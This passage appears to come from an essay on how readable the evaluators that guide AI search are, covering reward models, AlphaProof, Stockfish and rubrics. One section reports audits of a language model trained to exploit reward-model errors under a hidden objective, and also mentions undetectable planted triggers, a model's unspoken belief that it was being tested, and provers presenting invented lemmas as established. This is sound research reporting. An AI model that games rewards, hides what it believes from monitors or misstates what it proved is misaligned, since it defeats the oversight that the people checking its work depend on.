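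The method quickly becomes impractical for longer answers, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers and two quadrillion three-token answers. Rankings of single tokens may also be weak evidence of how the model scores a page of reasoning.

Another approach is to train separate scores for separate qualities. A reward model by Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second small network looks at the prompt and sets the weight of each:

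score = g₁(prompt) × r₁ + … + g₁₉(prompt) × r₁₉

An inspector can see, for instance, that one answer beat another because of its correctness rating. That explains the total score but not the individual ratings, just as KataGo's utility formula explains its total but not its separate terms. The name "correctness" describes what human raters were supposed to judge, but the network may have learned to reward confident wording instead. In this design a network also sets the weights, so even the trade-offs between qualities aren't fixed settings that people can read.

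### Audits of models with a hidden objective

Explanations of ordinary learned evaluators can't be checked against a known objective. To make such a check possible, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective that they knew but the auditors did not (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). The model learned about a list of fictional errors in reward models, such as a tendency to overrate recipes that contain chocolate, and was trained to exploit some of them. It also exploited errors on the list that this training had not covered.

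Four teams then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and they identified the objective using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches through the data. The fourth could only submit queries, and it failed. Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the exercise doesn't show how much each helped. Still, those teams described the objective well enough to predict new behaviour, such as the model adding chocolate to an unsuitable recipe.

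In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. On a benchmark of models with deliberately planted misalignment, AI agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to those models' training data.

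The descriptions are easier to use than lists of features, but training doesn't directly reward them for being true or clear. A description could contain a false detail and still help the second model rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. One finding came from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, where the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so in its output.

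An inspector could apply the same tool to a language model that judges reasoning steps. The tool's description might show that the judge represents an answer's confident tone, even though its written reasons don't mention it. The inspector would still have to change the tone to test whether it affects the judge's scores, and then predict scores for new answers.

If an inspector can only query a system, then under standard cryptographic assumptions someone can plant a trigger in it that no feasible number of queries will find.

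### The retreat from complete explanations

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks fully by splitting them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that this had proved difficult and that the team was now concentrating on work likely to help safety within about 18 months. The team has had more success translating activations into text. Tools that do this now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

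Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. If the same is true of models that serve as judges, their written reasons will reveal less about their scores, which makes it more urgent to look inside them.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda, Engels and colleagues write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they were disappointed by progress on ambitious reverse-engineering, and that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. Language-model search often involves all three.

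Cammarata disputes this assessment in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, and argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also reports being able to understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters, but presents the larger argument as a working hypothesis.

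If Cammarata is right, inspectors could find concepts much more easily by studying an evaluator's own neurons instead of training an autoencoder to approximate them. They would still have to combine what they found. AlphaZero's last shared layer has 16,384 activations, and even a correct label for each would not give a person a rule for predicting which of two new positions the network will score higher.

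## Evaluators that people can read, and what they cost

If people can't read a network's criterion, a designer can use the network only to guide the search and define success with a written test. A designer can also replace the network with an evaluator written as code. Each option requires more computing time, weakens the system's play or narrows the range of tasks it can handle.

### A network that orders and a check that decides

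Suppose a program is trying to open a safe. A network predicts which combinations the owner is likely to have chosen, and the program tries the likeliest first. If the predictions are bad, the program takes longer or stops before it reaches the right combination. But it can't report success while the safe is still shut, because it counts a combination as correct only if the lock opens.

This only works if the program can wait for the check before it acts. A program that proves theorems can wait, but AlphaZero has to move long before its search reaches checkmate. Errors in its value network therefore affect the moves it plays, even though the rules of chess define checkmate exactly.

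*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program modelled on AlphaZero. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A state consists of the facts available so far and the goals still to prove. An action is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the state, suggests tactics and estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. Lean runs each suggested tactic, and AlphaProof discards the invalid ones.

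Training gives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so the value V of a state is minus the number of steps left. If a proof splits into several goals, V counts only the longest branch. The search converts V into a score:

Q = γ^(−V − 1)

With γ = 0.9, a state one step from the end scores 1 and a state five steps away scores 0.66. Suppose the network wrongly estimates that a dead end is two steps from a proof and correctly estimates that a promising state is twelve steps away. Their scores are 0.90 and 0.31, so the search spends most of its early effort on the dead end. But Lean never reports that all the goals there are proved. The search either turns to the other state eventually or runs out of time, in which case AlphaProof returns nothing.

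AlphaProof grows a single search tree, without committing to any step along the way, until it finds a proof or a disproof or uses up its budget. The standard Lean program then rechecks the complete theorem and proof, and another command confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three usual axioms.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved. A TPU is Google's AI chip. In the last two rows, AlphaProof also trained on variants of each problem before attempting it.

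| Computation per problem | School competitions (miniF2F) | Past International Mathematical Olympiads, without geometry | Undergraduate competition (PutnamBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 TPU hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 TPU days, with extra training | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 TPU days, with extra training | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Increasing AlphaProof's computing time from two minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, raised the share of Olympiad problems it proved by about 10 percentage points. Even after 500 TPU days, it had no proof for more than 40% of them. None of these failures was a false proof that a mathematician had to catch.

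At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, taking two to three days on each. Together with a separate geometry program, it matched the score of a silver medallist. Some problems required finding an answer before proving it, so a language model guessed hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

Newer provers solve many more problems. *Eureka* (2026) describes a search that uses a general-purpose model with freely available weights and no special training in Lean. The search proved 670 of 672 PutnamBench problems. Across eight sets of problems, its first recorded run proved 83.4%, and restarting from saved work raised this to 94.2%, so many of the early failures needed only more time. The model's writing took 86% of the running time, and Lean's checking took 9%.

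The checker can also be the bottleneck. In *h1* (2026), every attempt at problem 125, an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, ran into Lean's time limits. Yet Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that their AI program, AlphaProof Nexus, had found a proof.

### When each check costs money

Checking is not always cheap. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study programs that generate candidate answers, rank them with a reward model and send only some of them to an expensive verifier. The program may stop only when the verifier accepts a candidate. Its cost is

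c_gen × (candidates generated and scored) + c_ver × (candidates verified)

Suppose generating and scoring a candidate uses 1 unit of resources and verifying it uses 10. Half the candidates get a high score, and 20% of these are correct. The other half get a low score, and 2% of these are correct.

| Candidates verified | Average cost per candidate generated | Chance that it yields a verified answer | Average cost of a verified answer |
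|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 11% | 100 |
| High scores only | 6 | 10% | 60 |
| Low scores only | 6 | 1% | 600 |

The last row shows what would happen if the reward model ranked candidates backwards. The program would need ten times as much computation, but it would still return a correct answer. If none of the low-scoring candidates were correct, it would search forever.

Dughmi and colleagues prove that, when the chances are known, the best policy is to verify a candidate if its chance of passing exceeds a threshold τ. With h as a candidate's chance of passing, τ solves

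c_ver × average of max(h − τ, 0) = τ × c_gen

In the example, τ is 1/6, so the program should verify the candidates with a 20% chance and skip those with a 2% chance. The average cost is then c_ver/τ, or 60.

In practice, these chances are unknown. The paper's method, ADAP, starts with a small budget, increases it in rounds, and in each round verifies the highest-scoring candidates it hasn't yet tried. It uses only the order of the scores. If a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, ADAP's average cost is at most 154 times that of the best policy. The measured costs were far below this very loose bound. ADAP used 1,819 cost units per problem on competition mathematics and 748 on programming, while the lowest-cost budgets chosen with hindsight used 602 and 180. A fixed budget with the same average cost as ADAP found a correct answer in only 74% of the mathematics trials and 88%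 of the programming trials.

Overoptimization can make the assumption about the order of scores false, because the reward model may give its highest scores to candidates it badly overrates. The program would then waste verifications on these candidates, but it would not return them.

The experiments left out every problem for which the language model had produced no correct candidate, which removed 33 of the 60 mathematics problems. Ranking candidates can't help with those problems. The mathematics verifier compared each answer with the published one, so it works only where somebody already knows the answer. The programming verifier ran hidden tests, and a program can pass every test and still fail on an input they didn't cover.

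### Game rules written by a language model

Tests can also guide a search for a program that another search then uses as its rules. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early version. Each node of the search tree is a Python program that predicts the next state and the reward, and each program is scored by the share of recorded transitions it predicts correctly.

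Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, apply the idea to ten board and card games. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the rules in English and five recorded games, and writes functions for the legal moves, the transitions, the end of the game and the rewards. Each recorded transition becomes a test, and the model revises the program when a test fails. Monte Carlo tree search then uses the finished program to play the game, running 1,000 simulations per move.

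An inspector here can read in the reward function how the winner is decided, whereas MuZero holds that information in a latent dynamics model. In most of the games, the search scores a new leaf by playing ten random games from it to the end, so even the leaf scores come from written rules. Random play gives only a rough estimate of how good a position is, but an inspector knows exactly what the score measures.

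In the five games without hidden information, the generated programs were correct, and search played about as well with them as with the true game code. In nine of all ten games, the method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when that model chose its moves directly. The opponents did not include a planner with a learned model, such as MuZero, so the results don't show how much playing strength the readable version loses.

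Games with hidden information showed the limits of testing. The program for Bargaining passed all its tests but got 1.7% of new transitions wrong. The program for gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase, still got more than a fifth of new transitions wrong after 500 calls to the language model. A search that uses such a program optimizes for the rewards as written, including any that the model wrote incorrectly.

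The language model can also write a value function, which scores unfinished games. There are no correct values to test the function against, so Lehrach and colleagues had the model write several and kept the winner of a tournament. Anyone can read the winning function, but the tournament shows only that it helps the program win. Adding a value function clearly improved play in Bargaining from one of the two seats and made little difference in most of the other games.

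### How Stockfish gave up its written evaluator

The chess engine Stockfish had a handwritten evaluator, now called the classical evaluation, that could print a trace of its calculation. The trace showed how much each term contributed to the score for White and for Black. A copy of the older source code, *nlproject / src /evaluate.cpp*, lists these terms, which include material, mobility, threats, passed pawns and space.

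Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in August 2020, as *Introducing NNUE evaluation* announced. They trained it on millions of positions, using evaluations from searches of moderate depth. For a time, Stockfish used both evaluators. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, the network scored positions where material was fairly balanced, and the written terms scored the rest.

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) reproduces the developers' note on a change to the trace, which in the new version printed the table of written terms and then a board with a value for each piece. To get a piece's value, the code removes the piece, runs the network again and puts the piece back. A user can then see how much the network's score depends on a knight, but not whether the knight matters because it attacks the king or because it blocks a pawn. The old table showed the calculation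 itself, whereas the piece values need not even add up to the total, because the worth of one piece can depend on another.

The developers removed the classical evaluation in July 2023. In their note, Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, they described it as probably the best of its kind but no longer important to the engine's strength, although it made up about a quarter of the code. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), the announcement of a build without it, reports a loss of 2.35 Elo points. At that difference, the weaker version would score about 49.7% against the stronger one.

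That figure covers only the removal of the last few uses of the written terms. The original switch to networks mattered much more. In the forum thread *In what file I can find stockfish's evaluation?* (2024), one participant recalls that Xiphos was the last engine with a classical evaluation in the top ten of a well-known ranking before networks took over.

Another participant in the thread fairly objects that "hand-crafted" doesn't mean that people can understand the result. Automatic tuning had adjusted the written terms, and few people could combine so many of them in their heads to predict which of two positions would score higher. Still, an inspector could trace any score to named terms. Users could also switch individual terms off, as a participant in another thread, *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, points out. Researchers who want to do the same to a network first have to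 find something in it that corresponds to a term.

### Rubrics that a model applies

A rubric lies between a written evaluator and a trained one. People write the criteria, a language model judges whether an answer meets each of them, and code adds up the points. For example:

score = 3 × (answers the question) + 1 × (cites a source) − 2 × (makes an unsupported claim)

The model fills each bracket with 0 or 1. An inspector can tell from the formula that an answer marked as making an unsupported claim scores at most 2, so it always loses to an answer that scores 3 just for answering the question. But what counts as unsupported depends on the model. Programmers can make a rubric more readable by replacing items with code where possible, such as code that checks whether a cited source exists.

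AlphaProof Nexus uses criteria of this kind to direct its search. Lean can check a finished proof, but it can't rank unfinished proofs by how promising they are. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore have language models compare unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. Code turns the comparisons into ratings, similar to chess ratings, and the search favours highly rated proofs. A result still counts as proved only if its proof passes Lean's check.

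The program solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted, for a few hundred dollars each. A simpler version without the ratings later solved the same nine, but cost more on the harder ones. That fits the idea that good ordering saves time, although the full program also had AlphaProof to help with individual steps.

The researchers then looked at the highest-rated unfinished proofs for some of the problems the program had failed to solve. Several relied on lemmas that the program had invented but presented as established results. Others left the whole difficulty in a single unproved lemma that restated the problem. These examples show what the program might have returned if it had relied on the ratings to make the final decision, but because they came only from failures, they don't show how often the ratings were wrong.

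### Can people give the search a new goal?

People might be able to replace an evaluator even if they can't read it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed something similar, which he calls "retargeting the search", for networks that learn to search internally. If a network contains a general-purpose search, people could find where it stores its target and put the intended goal there. In a system with external search, people already know where the evaluator is, so they can skip the hardest step.

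Critics replied that a search contains more than a target. A* search, a standard method for finding routes, shows the problem. It explores the state with the lowest value of

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g(s) is the distance travelled so far and h(s) is a heuristic, an estimate of the distance that remains. If someone changes the destination but keeps a heuristic tuned to the old one, the search keeps exploring in the wrong direction. One critic also argued that a system able to consider only a handful of plans has done most of its work by the time it compares them, because so much depends on which plans it thought of.

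Wentworth answered that a search can often produce its own heuristics by relaxing the problem. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, a heuristic that works for any destination. But he agreed that most of the remaining alignment work would be in specifying the problem, and possibly in the subgoals and heuristics.

When the goal of an external search changes, straight-line distance adjusts at once because its formula takes the destination as an input, but a value network trained for one goal does not adjust. If a programmer edits AlphaZero's rule for winning, the scores of finished games change immediately, but the network keeps the estimates it learned from millions of games under the old rule.

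Reversing the sign of those estimates wouldn't be enough, even if the new rule only made the checkmated side the winner. The old values describe games in which both sides tried to give checkmate, but under the new rule both would try to receive it and would play differently from the first move. The policy prior would also be wrong, because it would give almost no weight to the moves that now win. The programmer would have to run self-play and training again.

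The code world models are easier to retarget. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar design in which one function returns each player's payoff at the end of the game. If someone edits that function, a search that scores its leaves by random play follows the new payoffs without any training. A value function written in code would still need rewriting, but a programmer could see which lines referred to the old goal.

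Each theorem given to AlphaProof is a new goal. Its network can handle new goals because it receives the goal as part of the state and was trained on about 80 million different statements. Extra training on variants of a problem adapts the network's suggestions to that problem. With 500 TPU days of this training, AlphaProof solved 58.3% of the Olympiad problems, compared with 43.7% for 12 hours of search alone. When the suggestions remain poor, Lean still prevents AlphaProof from returning a proof of a different theorem.

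Rewriting a language-model judge's prompt doesn't make the prompt a more reliable guide to the judge's rankings, although it looks like an even easier way to retarget an evaluator.

### When the written criterion is wrong

Most tasks have no counterpart to Lean. Nobody can write a complete test for a persuasive essay or a considerate care plan, so designers may settle for something they can measure. Suppose a clinic's scheduling program minimizes the average waiting time. Three patients arrive together; two need 10 minutes and one needs 60. Seeing the short appointments first gives an average wait of 10 minutes, while starting with the long one gives about 43. The program will always put the patient who needs 60 minutes last, even in an emergency, because the formula doesn't include urgency. Anyone can read the formula and work out what the program will do, which makes the mistake easier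 to find but doesn't prevent it.

Mathematics has the same problem despite its exact checks. Lean can verify that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this specification risk. One of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved concerned the "density" of a set of numbers, a term with several definitions. Nexus proved a version that used one definition. After experts changed the statement to specify another, it proved that version too.

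*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, and reports that contributors have corrected 291 that did not match their intended meaning. Some were bad translations, some left out conditions that mathematicians take for granted, and in others the original source was wrong. Contributors now look for such errors by proving simple facts about each new definition and by having AI provers try to prove or disprove the statements. A surprisingly easy proof often means the statement is wrong.

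A proof checker also needs protection from the programs that use it. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) lists ways a supposed solution can fail, such as altering the theorem or assuming extra axioms. The checking software can also have bugs, such as the now-fixed one behind Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

An audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven differed slightly in meaning but were still reasonable problems. Four were impossible to prove as written. The other three were weaker than intended, so Lean could accept a proof that did not establish the original claim.
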